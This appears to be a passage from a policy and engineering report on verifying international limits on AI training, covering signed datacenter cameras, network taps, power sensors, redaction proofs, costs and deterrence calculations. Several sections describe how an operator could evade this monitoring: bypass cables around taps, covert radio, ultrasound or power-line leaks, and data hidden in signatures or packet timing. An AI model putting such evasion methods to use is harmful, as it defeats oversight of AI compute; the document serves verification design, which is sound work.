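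In *Authentication in Arms Control*, Tolk (2015) applies authentication to both equipment and data. The hardware and software must report a facility's condition accurately, and the data must come from the right device at the right time and stay unaltered. Signatures and challenges authenticate the data, but someone still has to examine the equipment.

According to Brotz, both processes test whether a device does everything the parties agreed on and nothing else. Some checks are exact, such as comparing the hash of the camera's software with that of the agreed copy. Others require judgement. For example, an engineer who compares a finished circuit board with its drawing has to work out what each part does and may overlook one that does something extra. Brotz proposes checking each stage of the design against the previous one, from the written requirements to the finished device. He also proposes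 testing each comparison method on deliberately modified designs to learn how often it misses a change.

American working groups took up these problems in 1999 and 2000. In *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, Tolk and Benz (2018) still call it a challenge to give both parties the same level of assurance at the same time.

### How Open Skies certified its cameras

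The Treaty on Open Skies, in force since 2002, lets its members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* lists four permitted types of sensor: optical cameras, video cameras, infrared scanners and a form of radar. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017), the finest permitted resolution is 30 centimetres, slightly coarser than commercial satellite images. That is enough to tell a tank from a truck, according to the camera maker Teledyne Imaging. The sensors must be commercially available to every member, and members can improve them only by agreement.

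Members of the Treaty on Open Skies jointly certify the aircraft and sensors. According to GKToday's *Treaty on Open Skies*, a short study guide, certification confirms that the aircraft carries only permitted sensors, that their resolution stays within the limit, and that there are no unauthorised systems on board. This can take a lot of work. Defense Mirror's *Russia To Use Digital Video Cameras On Surveillance Flights* reports that Russia ran about 300 flight and ground tests of its digital equipment over three years and shared the results with all members. Fifty foreign experts attended a preliminary certification. For the final one, 64 experts from 22 states checked the aircraft on the ground, tested the cameras and studied the procedure for processing the data.

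A datacenter agreement could also limit resolution, for example to 100 pixels per metre for aisle cameras. A rack 60 centimetres wide would then span 60 pixels, so its removal would be obvious. A face 16 centimetres wide would span 16 pixels, generally too few to identify a stranger, and text on a laptop screen would be unreadable. The lens and sensor should impose the limit, since software meant to discard detail could secretly keep it. Only the cameras pointed at seals and power meters would need higher resolution.

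Open Skies is an imperfect comparison. The observing team has to finish its mission within 96 hours of arriving, while a datacenter camera stays in the operator's building for years after its certification. Careful certification also did not stop the United States from leaving the treaty in 2020 or Russia from leaving in 2021.

### Who should build the camera?

Brotz treats a camera as belonging to whichever party last had sole control of it. Buying an ordinary commercial camera therefore doesn't make it neutral. If the operator orders the camera and stores it until the inspectors arrive, the inspectors have to treat it as the operator's.

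| Arrangement | How the other side gains confidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier builds the camera | The operator takes copies apart and checks everything the camera sends | A hidden microphone, radio or memory |
| Operator builds the camera | The verifier takes copies apart | An altered capture path or a copied device key |
| Both build it, and the verifier picks copies at random | Both know the design, and the verifier examines some copies in its own laboratory | A flaw that both sides miss |
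| Two cameras side by side, with separate makers and keys | Each side relies on its own camera | The verifier's camera may still spy |

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron point out in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (2012) that most IAEA inspections use equipment that the inspecting side designs and builds. They looked for a better arrangement for measuring nuclear warheads, where each side wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private.

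In one procedure, both sides develop the device together, then the host certifies several identical copies. The inspectors choose one copy at random for the measurement and take at least one other home to dismantle. The remaining copies are stored under joint seal as spares. The host can use a device it has certified, but it can't know in advance which copies the inspectors will dismantle. Both sides test the chosen device together before using it.

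The procedure depends on an unbroken chain of custody. The host guards the certified copies until the measurement, and the inspectors must also watch the ones they choose from the moment they pick them. Each signed camera should generate its key after the selection, so that neither side can copy it in private. MacArthur and colleagues concede that how to do random selection in practice is not well understood and that joint development has been only partly demonstrated.

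If the operator and the verifier each install a camera, side by side, they don't need a single device that everyone trusts. If both cameras show the same quiet aisle, an outsider has good reason to believe them, because the two sides have opposite reasons to lie. Having its own camera also protects the operator if the verifier forges footage of a violation. But if one camera shows a technician opening a rack and the other shows an empty aisle, an outsider can't tell from the footage alone which is false.

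### Taking random cameras apart

Random teardown can help either side. The verifier would look for changes that falsify the picture, and the operator for parts that spy. Suppose that five of 200 cameras contain an alteration and the laboratory destroys 20 chosen at random. The chance that all 20 are clean is

(180 × 179 × 178 × 177 × 176) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) ≈ 0.59

so the chance of finding at least one altered camera is about 41 per cent. A simpler general formula is

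1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the share of altered cameras and *n* the number destroyed. With *p* = 0.025 and *n* = 20, it gives 40 per cent.

The simple formula is an approximation because it doesn't account for the stock shrinking with each draw. Each clean camera the laboratory destroys raises the share of altered ones among the rest. The error is small when the sample is a small part of the stock, but if the laboratory destroyed 100 of the 200 cameras, the formula would give 92 per cent instead of the true 97.

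Both calculations assume that the laboratory recognises every altered camera it opens. If it recognises only half of them, the 41 per cent falls to about 23 per cent. With perfect recognition, the laboratory would have to destroy 90 cameras to reach 95 per cent.

Deciding by lot where each camera hangs gives additional protection. Suppose that every spot in the hall is in view of three cameras, and that the operator can hide an action only where all three are altered. If the five altered cameras hang at random among 200 positions, the chance that any particular group of three are all altered is

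(5 × 4 × 3) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198) ≈ 0.0000076

Even with 200 such groups in the hall, the operator would have at most about a 1 in 660 chance of finding a usable spot. This assumes the alteration affects only a few cameras. If the same flaw is in all 200, their positions don't matter, though one competent teardown might reveal it.

### Cross-checking devices that each side trusts alone

Cankaya argues that rivals should put little effort into building a complex processor that both can trust. He cites researchers who hid a malicious change in a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which left no extra circuit to find. He also notes that nuclear arms-control researchers have worked on mutually trusted electronics for three decades without getting beyond extremely simple chips. He proposes instead that each side use processors it alone trusts and check what the other side's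 devices send.

With a network tap, the check uses passive optical splitters, which copy the light in a cable and are simple enough for both sides to inspect. One splitter gives the operator a copy of the hashes that the verifier's tap sends out, and the operator computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic. If even one bit differs, the tap is faulty or leaking information. The operator's gateway can also choose when to forward the hashes, so the tap can't hide information in their timing. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the gateway hasn't changed the hashes.

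The method works because both sides start from exactly the same bits, which two separate cameras never produce. Sensors a few centimetres apart capture slightly different scenes, and random noise would differ even if they shared a lens, so the hashes of their footage won't match. People or software could compare what the pictures show, such as whether a door is open, but hidden data could go undetected. A spying camera that used 1 per cent of a 4-megabit-per-second feed could send 40 kilobits of hidden data a second, several times the rate needed for compressed speech.

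The two sides can solve part of the problem by sharing one image sensor and sending its digital output to two processors, one from each side. Both processors can then compress and hash identical data, and the sides can compare the results. But the sensor is itself a chip that both sides would have to trust, and Cankaya's argument does not remove that need. Random teardown should be more effective for the sensor than for a processor, because the sensor is simpler.

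His approach works best here if the video stays in the building and only signed hashes leave it. The operator can recompute every hash from the stored video, so the camera can't hide a recording in the hashes. But many signature schemes put a fresh random number into each signature, and if the verifier secretly knew the camera's key, the camera could use that number to smuggle out about 32 bytes a second, or 2.8 megabytes a day. A scheme in which each message has only one valid signature prevents this.

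### What an honest camera reveals

A camera with no hidden parts can still reveal much more than the hall's layout and equipment. An intelligence service could use footage of staff to learn who works there, when they work and whom it might try to recruit. The footage might also show a password or project name on an unlocked screen.

Status lights on network equipment often flicker as data passes, and a camera that takes 30 frames a second can capture rhythms of up to 15 cycles a second. The roughly once-a-second rhythm of training might therefore be visible in the lights. This could help expose a forbidden run, but it could also let a rival learn when the operator trains its permitted models and how long each run takes.

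| Remedy | What the verifier receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review on site | A look at selected footage, but no copy | Inspectors remember what they see |
| Fixed masks | Pictures with agreed areas missing | Nobody can see what happens behind a mask |
| Automated analysis | Alarms | The software may miss an unfamiliar trick |
| Commitments with random disclosure | Hashes now, selected footage later | A random choice rarely hits a single event |
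| Zero-knowledge proofs | A redacted picture and a proof that it is genuine | Very slow for video |

### Review, masks and alarms

In on-site review, inspectors watch the footage in a room at the datacenter and leave without a copy. They need a trustworthy way to check the signatures, because the operator could otherwise show them a different recording. The 200 cameras record 441,600 hours of video in the 92 days between visits, which is too much to watch, so someone or something has to select what the inspectors see.

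A fixed mask hides the same area of every picture, such as the area showing a screen or a network switch. The camera can apply the mask before signing, so the hidden pixels never leave it. Alternatively, the camera can sign the full picture in a way that lets the operator remove parts later. For example, it can divide the picture into tiles, hash each tile separately and sign the list of hashes. The operator then withholds the secret tiles and supplies only their hashes, and the verifier can still check the signature. The camera should add a random number to each tile before hashing it. Otherwise, the verifier could guess what a simple tile shows and confirm the guess by comparing hashes.

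A 4K picture divides into 144 tiles of 240 by 240 pixels. If the encoder compresses each tile independently, hashing every tile once a second adds about 400 megabytes a day, less than 1 per cent of the video's size. *Pinto* describes a related system for cheap cameras, in which the owner can blur parts of a video after recording without invalidating the original signatures.

Every masking method also hides violations in the area it covers. If the mask covers a switch, staff could plug in an extra cable without being seen. The verifier would want a seal or another sensor on anything the camera is not allowed to show.

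Automated analysis reduces the flow of information far more. A program could report one yes-or-no result per camera per hour, for example whether anyone opened a rack outside an announced repair. For 200 cameras, that is 4,800 results, or 600 bytes, a day, compared with 8.64 terabytes of video. Nuclear researchers call a similar arrangement an information barrier. MacArthur and colleagues describe equipment that measures a secret quantity but reports only whether it exceeds an agreed threshold.

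Both sides have to trust the program's answers. Each could run the program on the same stored video, using its own computer inside the building, and the two outputs should match exactly. Inspectors could test the program by having someone wheel out a dummy rack at a time they choose and checking whether the alarm goes off. They still wouldn't know how well the program would detect a deception that nobody has thought of.

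### Hashes now, footage later

The verifier can also hold only hashes of the footage, which commit the operator to the original recordings, and later demand the footage for hours it chooses. The operator then discloses only a small part of its footage, but the verifier must be able to treat a refusal as a breach, as Iran showed when it withheld recordings.

Random choice works well against frequent cheating. If 1 per cent of the recorded hours contain a violation, 300 random hours will include at least one with probability

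1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Random disclosure by itself is a poor way to catch brief events such as the removal of a rack, which are the events cameras are best at recording. If the removal takes an hour and appears on three cameras, only three of the 441,600 hours of footage show it. A random sample of 300 hours has about a 0.2 per cent chance of including one of them.

The verifier would do better to use other evidence to choose which footage to review. A door contact that registers an opening at 02:10 narrows the search to a few cameras and minutes. Software can screen all the footage, while inspectors review random hours that it did not flag. If the footage stays on site, inspectors can also run better software on it later, so an operator has to worry about tricks that only future software will detect.

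### Proving that a redacted picture is genuine

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything beyond the statement itself. The operator might hold a full picture *I* with the camera's signature *s*, and show the verifier only a redacted picture *R*. It would then prove that

*R* = T(*I*) and *s* is a valid signature on *I*

where T is the agreed change, for instance blacking out a rectangle. The verifier never sees *I* and doesn't have to trust the editing software.

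*VerITAS* (Datta, Chen and Boneh, 2024) made such proofs possible for pictures of about 30 megapixels, and a verifier can check each proof in less than a second. *HyperVerITAS* (Greiner, Mowery and Soni, 2026) reports that producing a proof with VerITAS took 75 to 120 gigabytes of memory per picture. It also reports that VerITAS needed about ten minutes for the signed hash of one of the three colour channels, plus 3.4 minutes to prove a conversion to greyscale. HyperVerITAS proved the cropping of a 33-megapixel picture in 6.6 minutes on a laptop, using 27 gigabytes of memory.

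Greiner and colleagues also found that VerITAS's greyscale proof leaks the rounding error at each pixel, which may be enough to reconstruct the original picture closely. A datacenter operator would therefore want its own experts to check the proof system before relying on it to protect secrets.

Published times vary widely for proving that a picture was changed only by blacking out part of it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites a redaction scheme that takes less than a second for an ultra-high-definition picture. In *Eva*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues give about 16 microseconds per pixel for what appears to be the same scheme, or more than two minutes for a 4K frame.

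Video is much harder because it has so many frames and the encoder discards information. Eva handles compressed video, but proving one minute of edited 720p footage took about two and a half hours on a consumer desktop, or 5.5 microseconds per pixel. At that speed, one second of a 4K feed would take

3,840 × 2,160 × 30 × 0.0000055 ≈ 1,370 seconds

or about 23 minutes. One hour from one camera would take 57 days. Frolov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zk-Cinema*, have since developed a video format that reduces the work of proving edits, but they claim only competitive performance relative to earlier systems.

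Proofs for selected stills look practical. If proving time falls in proportion to the number of pixels, HyperVerITAS would need about 100 seconds for a 4K still. An operator could then prove one redacted still for every minute of a disputed hour in about 100 minutes. The camera would have to sign a special hash of the uncompressed stills, because proofs about ordinary hashes such as SHA-256 take far too much computing for large pictures.

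For simple masks, separately hashed tiles achieve almost the same result as zero-knowledge proofs with hardly any computing. The proofs are more useful where tiles aren't enough. *Two-Level IVC* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove that an AI model ran correctly on signed video without showing the video. The operator could use this proof to support a report of "no alarm", though it wouldn't establish that the model notices everything it should. Proofs about small pieces of data are already quick. In *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026), it took 0.64 seconds to prove that a hidden location lay within a given distance of a public point. A similar method might prove that a signed power reading stayed below a limit.

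### Does more assurance always mean more exposure?

In an August 2026 article for War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, Daley argues that closer monitoring gives the verifier more assurance but may expose valuable information. Protecting that information leaves some doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand closer monitoring. With cameras, the operator might mask a network switch to protect its network design. Critics in the other country might point to the blind spot, and that country's negotiators might then ask for a camera behind the rack.

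Daley builds on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because giving inspectors access can reveal weaknesses that an adversary could exploit in a war. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work share a building. A datacenter may use the same chips to serve commercial customers, researchers and the military.

Daley thinks better analysis helps the verifier uncover secrets as well as treaty violations. Software that detects a forbidden training run may also infer how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are, especially when it combines the treaty data with satellite pictures and job advertisements. The operator also has to consider what future software might extract from data it hands over today. For example, a rival might store years of harmless-looking video and later learn to read the status lights in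 it.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call the same conflict the transparency-security tradeoff. Being transparent enough to show compliance is believed to make a state less secure. They consider this the central political challenge for some agreements, but are more optimistic. Even if a treaty has to cover secret military uses of AI, they think states could verify rules for datacenter computing within a few years with a serious effort. One of their schemes combines narrow-purpose verification hardware in each datacenter with a separate datacenter that both sides have verified, where privacy-preserving computations can check the evidence. They also note that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

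Daley accepts that new technology can allow states to verify more while intruding less, but says this is only half of the issue. He proposes requiring "filterability", which means that the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected party should be able to check what the other side collected, kept and disclosed. He considers it unproven that monitoring of frontier computing can meet this requirement against a hostile state.

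Cameras may come closer than many other sensors to earning both sides' trust without exposing secrets, because the parties can choose what the lens sees. A low-resolution sensor never records the text on a screen, so no future software can recover it. Properly protected hashes reveal nothing about the video unless the operator discloses it. Sending full video abroad doesn't protect secrets, because the disclosure can't be undone. The case for filterable cameras is therefore good for doors, seals and meter cabinets, but much weaker for open racks and repair benches.

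The parties would still have to agree on how much footage the verifier may demand. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt each government should accept. That year's treaty did not ban underground tests, which were the tests that needed inspections.

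## How much would signed cameras add to a full verification system?

In a full verification system, other devices would supply most of the evidence about AI training, and signed cameras would mainly stop the operator from interfering with those devices. The amount of footage a government demands will depend on what other evidence it has.

### One complete arrangement

Suppose the operator divides the 200-rack hall into 25 pods, each with eight racks and 512 accelerators. The verifier wants to confirm that nobody uses the accelerators for a forbidden training run.

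A metal enclosure surrounds each pod, and data should pass through it only on a few optical fibres, each with a network tap. The tap diverts a little of the light to a device that hashes the traffic, adds the time and signs the result. The operator keeps the traffic itself. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator must give the matching data to a secured computer, which re-runs the work and reports whether the work matches what the operator declared.

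A power sensor on each pod's supply helps estimate how much its accelerators compute. Signed cameras film the hall doors and the outside of the enclosures, taps and power sensors. Inspectors arrive unannounced, open a few enclosures and compare the contents with photographs taken at installation.

The hall would need about 60 cameras. Two per pod could cover its door and cable entry, and ten more could cover the entrances and the point where the fibres leave the building. The cameras don't have to film 120 metres of rack fronts because the racks are behind metal walls.

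### Where the taps go

Engineers call traffic between a datacenter and the outside world north-south, and traffic among its own machines east-west. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that north-south taps would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the datacenter's price. East-west taps would cost more, about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, because accelerators exchange far more data with one another than with the outside world. Cankaya expects the verifier to record random samples of east-west traffic.

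Short connections inside a rack often use copper, and no simple splitter can copy an electrical signal. Cankaya expects copper taps to be costly and to need at least a year before manufacturing could start. Taps on the fibres leaving a pod therefore miss what its accelerators send one another. At the speed assumed earlier, 4×10¹⁴ operations a second per accelerator, one pod working alone would need

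10²⁵ ÷ (512 × 4×10¹⁴) ≈ 4.9×10⁷ seconds

or about 565 days, to reach the example limit of 10²⁵ operations. Watching the traffic between pods may be enough for a limit that high, but it would not be enough for a much lower one.

The operator can still hide messages in north-south traffic that is hashed. Network packets have header fields that can hold almost any number, and the timing of packets can also carry information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway that overwrites those fields with random numbers and evens out the timing. To keep either side from choosing the random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines them. If one side picks 7 and the other picks 8, the result could be the last digit of their sum, 5.

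Cankaya and colleagues expect developing a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. The gateway would stop the results of a secret computation from leaving the datacenter through the tapped cables, but it would not prevent the computation itself. They assume that someone physically monitors the building to ensure there is no other route out, and they leave the design of that monitoring to others.

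### Ways around the taps

In his May 2026 study for MIRI, Cankaya surveyed how data could leave a pod without passing through a tap. In one experiment he cites, ordinary memory chips sent 100,000 bits a second by radio through 15 centimetres of concrete. In another, ultrasound carried 17 million bits a second through about six centimetres of steel. A hidden transmitter could also use the power cables or the cooling water.

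Blocking every leak would be very expensive, so he tolerates a few kilobits a second. At 5 kilobits a second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each would take

70×10⁹ × 8 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 1.1×10⁸ seconds

or about three and a half years. Pods that train a model together exchange large amounts of data at every step, so a leak this small is useless for ordinary joint training.

The most data a channel can carry per second is

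*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

where *B* is the range of frequencies available, *S* the strength of the signal and *N* the strength of the noise. A power cable with a usable range of 10 kilohertz carries up to 10,000 bits a second if signal and noise are equally strong. If the noise is 100 times stronger, the maximum falls to about 144. Metal walls and filters weaken the signal, and jammers add noise. Cankaya also proposes a glass plate under each rack that shatters if someone drills through it from below.

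Tolerating a leak of a few kilobits a second is more reasonable under a ban on training than under a ban on particular uses. A leak of 5 kilobits a second could carry 54 megabytes of text a day, roughly a hundred books. If someone secretly used a permitted model for forbidden work, this rate might be enough to get the answers out. Cankaya would combine the limit with other defences, such as regularly wiping the machines' memory.

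An employee can carry out far more data than these leaks allow. A leak of 5 kilobits a second adds up to about 5 gigabytes in the 92 days between the inspectors' visits, while a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive holds 200 times as much. Jammers and filters can't stop someone from carrying out a drive. A camera probably won't see the drive, but it can show who opened an enclosure, so that guards know whom to search.

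### What it would cost

Cankaya estimates that the parts needed to protect eight racks against these leaks would cost about $35,000 to $150,000, or roughly 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the racks' price. Guarding and inspection would cost extra. He spent three weeks on the study and had difficulty pricing the power filters, which he expects to be the main expense.

The table applies his estimates to the hall, whose accelerators are worth $384 million at the price assumed earlier. The costs of cameras ($10,000 each) and guards ($100,000 a year each) are assumptions. A post staffed day and night needs about five guards.

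| Item | Rough cost for 200 racks |
|---|---|
| Protection against leaks, 25 pods | $0.9–3.8 million |
| North-south taps | Under $40,000 |
| East-west taps | $0.8–5.8 million |
| 60 signed cameras | $0.6 million |
| Two guard posts | $1 million a year |
| Taking ten racks apart | Up to $19 million each time |

The equipment would cost 0.6 to 2.6 per cent of the accelerators' value. The tap costs in this estimate are somewhat too low, because Cankaya's percentages refer to the whole datacenter rather than just the accelerators. Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on a cost below 10 per cent, ideally below 1 per cent. Cameras are a small part of the total, and even at three times the assumed price they would cost less than two years of guarding. Frequent destructive inspections would be much harder to afford.

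### Taking the cameras away

Without cameras, the taps and sensors still work, but the verifier can't be sure that all the traffic and power pass through them. A technician could run an extra fibre around a tap and an extra power cable around a sensor. A tamper-responding housing would not react, because nobody has touched the device inside it. Inspectors would find the cables only if they came while the cables were there. If inspectors come at random about once every 30 days and the cables stay for three days, the chance of that is about 10 per cent.

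If cameras are the only safeguard left, the operator can start a forbidden training run on the declared accelerators without adding cables or moving anything in the hall. The cameras would still be useful for an agreement that only limits how many chips each side may own. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying such a cap requires assurance that there are no undeclared clusters, but not knowledge of what the declared chips compute. Cameras can help confirm that declared chips have not been moved to an undeclared cluster.

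To see how the layers work together, suppose that the taps have a 0.6 chance of exposing a forbidden run, the power sensors 0.5 and the inspectors 0.3. If the chances are independent, at least one layer exposes it with probability

1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.86

But if the technician bypasses the taps and the power sensors in the same night, only the inspectors' 0.3 remains. Signed cameras with a 0.5 chance of exposing the technician would raise this to

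1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65

| Layers in the hall | Run through the normal cables | Run through a bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Taps, power sensors and inspectors | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| The same, with signed cameras | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| The same, with footage the operator can replace | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Signed cameras alone | 0 | No bypass needed |

To apply the earlier condition for deterrence, suppose the operator would lose 100 if exposed and gain 60 from a secret run. A 0.86 chance of detection deters the run because the expected loss is 86, but a 0.3 chance doesn't, because the expected loss is only 30. Since the operator chooses its method, the verifier has to plan for the one it is least likely to detect. Cameras raise the expected loss for that method to 65, just enough to deter the run.

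These probabilities are invented, and the cameras' 0.5 is the hardest to justify. If the operator can stage a false scene in front of the right cameras, the chance of detecting a bypass falls back to 0.3. But the table shows that cameras can more than double the chance of detection if the operator uses a bypass, while making no difference if it uses the normal cables. An average across all methods of cheating would therefore understate what cameras add against a bypass.

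Baker and colleagues list cameras among 15 "supplementary" mechanisms, which they consider either too limited to complete any of the main verification tasks or clearly possible to circumvent even if implemented well. This is a fair judgement of cameras on their own, but it understates their importance to Cankaya's design, in which the taps are the main source of evidence and can be trusted only with physical monitoring. Baker and colleagues also note that trying to get around a weak mechanism may set off a stronger one. For example, an operator faking a camera's view may need several technicians, any of whom could talk to the verifier.

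### Guards or unattended devices?

Cankaya wouldn't rely on unattended tamper protection alone, so he wants cameras, sensors or guards to continuously watch the site's perimeter, the taps' cables, who enters or leaves, and which devices they touch. Inspectors would check other things, such as seals and the taps' optical parts, by random sampling.

Others hope to need fewer visits. Tobisch and colleagues' radio measurements and Aarne's proposed site-wide proofs could cover many more sites than inspectors could. Cankaya also wants to eliminate manual inspection where possible, partly because the system would have to screen millions of computing tasks a day. He insists on physical monitoring of the equipment, but a computer can check the tasks.

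The number of inspectors needed grows quickly with the number of sites. If a country declared 100 halls and each needed two inspectors present at all times, the verifier would need about 1,000 people, more than the roughly 800 in the IAEA's safeguards department. Resident inspectors also learn what the operator wants to keep secret. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator's staff accompany inspectors, as in nuclear arms control.

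Still, someone has to respond when a camera shows an open enclosure. A resident inspector could arrive within minutes, but a team from abroad might need two days, and by then any cable added inside could be gone. The recording would still show that someone had opened the enclosure, but perhaps not what they did inside. A reasonable compromise is to station a few inspectors in each region who can reach any hall within hours, and to use the camera feeds to decide where to send them.

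Better tamper protection would only partly reduce the need for people. Even a perfect housing protects just the device inside it, and the operator can still run a cable through the space outside it, so somebody or something has to watch the room.

### When does a signature add little?

The value of a signature depends on who controls the path from the camera to the viewer.

| Arrangement | What protects the evidence | What a signature adds | Main weakness |
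|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | They see the hall themselves | A record that can convince people who weren't there | Cost, fatigue and access to secrets |
| Cameras on the verifier's own cables | The operator can't reach the cables or the recorder | Little, as long as this is true | Long cables through the operator's building |
| Signed cameras on the operator's network | The signature | Almost all the protection against edited footage | A stolen device key or a false picture before signing |

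If the verifier's cable runs 20 metres from the camera to a locked room that the verifier's own staff guard, the operator has hardly any opportunity to replace the video, and the signature is mostly a precaution. If the cable runs 300 metres above the operator's ceilings, the verifier has to guard the whole length or rely on the signature. A signature adds so little data that it makes sense to include one even when the cable is short.

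A signature also adds little if the operator's easiest attack is to stage the scene, or if the operator can withhold the recording with little penalty. In both cases the money would be better spent on something like a second camera angle or a connection that sends the video out immediately.

Signing adds the most when inspectors are usually absent, the video crosses the operator's network, and a third party may have to judge a dispute. Most halls would meet these conditions if a treaty covered hundreds of them. In one closely guarded building, ordinary cameras under the verifier's control might work almost as well as signed ones.

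### Telling a fault from cheating

With dozens of cameras, taps and sensors, something will often go wrong in an honest hall. Suppose each of the 60 cameras has one unexplained gap a year. That makes about 15 gaps in 92 days. Suppose also that the power sensors raise ten false alarms in the same period. If the two kinds of fault are independent, the expected number of times that one falls within ten minutes of the other is

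15 × 10 × 20 ÷ 132,480 ≈ 0.023

since a gap can come up to ten minutes before or after an alarm, and 92 days have 132,480 minutes. Such a coincidence would happen about once in 11 years, so the verifier has good reason to investigate one.

The calculation fails if the faults have a common cause. A brief power cut can stop a camera and disturb a power sensor at once, and an operator could cause such a cut deliberately. The verifier should therefore give the cameras batteries and compare the time of the fault with records from equipment on a different power supply.

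Waiting for two alarms also means missing more violations. With the earlier figures for taps and power sensors, the probability that at least one detects a violation is 0.8, but the probability that both do is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A sensible policy would be to ask the operator for an explanation after a single alarm and require stronger evidence before making an accusation.

Baker and colleagues describe steps for handling ambiguous findings. The verifier first asks for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. It can then focus on the suspicious site, for example by interviewing more staff or checking more chips. If this doesn't resolve the ambiguity, the two sides can allow more intrusive checks. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also suggest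 partial penalties, so that an operator can't build up a serious violation from many ambiguous ones.

Cankaya mentions the overconfident intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as an example of the danger of escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. Cameras can make the evidence less ambiguous. If a tap stops sending hashes, its last messages may look the same whether a part failed or someone cut a wire. Footage of an empty aisle makes a fault more likely, and footage of a technician with a cable cutter needs an explanation. In the earlier formula, this raises *a*, the chance that other parties accept an anomaly as proof of cheating. With a detection chance of 0.86, a cost of 100 and a gain of 60, *a* must be above

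60 ÷ 86 ≈ 0.70

to deter the operator. If footage raises *a* from 0.5 to 0.8, the expected loss rises from 43 to about 69, and cheating no longer pays. The taps and sensors detect exactly as much as before.

The signature is especially useful here because the operator may claim that the verifier forged the footage. The signature would not resolve the dispute if the camera failed at the same time as the tap, so each tap should be in view of two cameras with separate power supplies.

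The two sides could also limit how many unexplained gaps each camera may have. A camera that averages one gap a year has about a 0.2 per cent chance of three or more in 92 days. If ten cameras cover the most important taps and the operator is honest, at least one camera would have that many gaps in a 92-day period about once every 12 years. A single limit for the whole hall would be weaker, because an operator could use the entire allowance on the one camera that matters.

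### What has anyone built?

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published afterwards by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects under way. Amodo is building a pilot with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s, in which a second computation checks the declared work. It is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and memory wipes.

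In the second project, a startup called Lucid Computing has put monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the protections, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is a stronger test than a demonstration by the equipment's developers.

Amodo does not mention cameras in its description of either project. Nobody seems to have published a test of signed cameras guarding taps in a working datacenter, so the example's 0.5 for the cameras is not based on a measurement.

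Other parts of the system are also at an early stage. In April 2026, Cankaya was still calling for pilots of network taps, beginning with inference. His defences against leaks are a proposal, and he expects the parties to an agreement to want a prototype that a red team has attacked. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes that confidence that inference checks would substantially slow training requires meeting at least one of three thresholds: accounting for more than 95 per cent of the computation, wiping memory every few minutes, or reducing hidden channels in the model's output to below 0.01 per cent of capacity. Its author knew of no prototype that had met any of them.

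A fairly simple test of the camera layer could give a red team the operator's role in a small hall for three months, with copies of the cameras to practise on. The team would try to lay a cable around a tap without the reviewers noticing, at times it chose and amid ordinary repairs. If the reviewers caught 30 out of 30 independent attempts, they could be 95 per cent confident that the true chance of detection against those methods was above 90 per cent. The test would also show how often the cameras fail for innocent reasons, which both sides need to know before they can agree what counts as suspicious.
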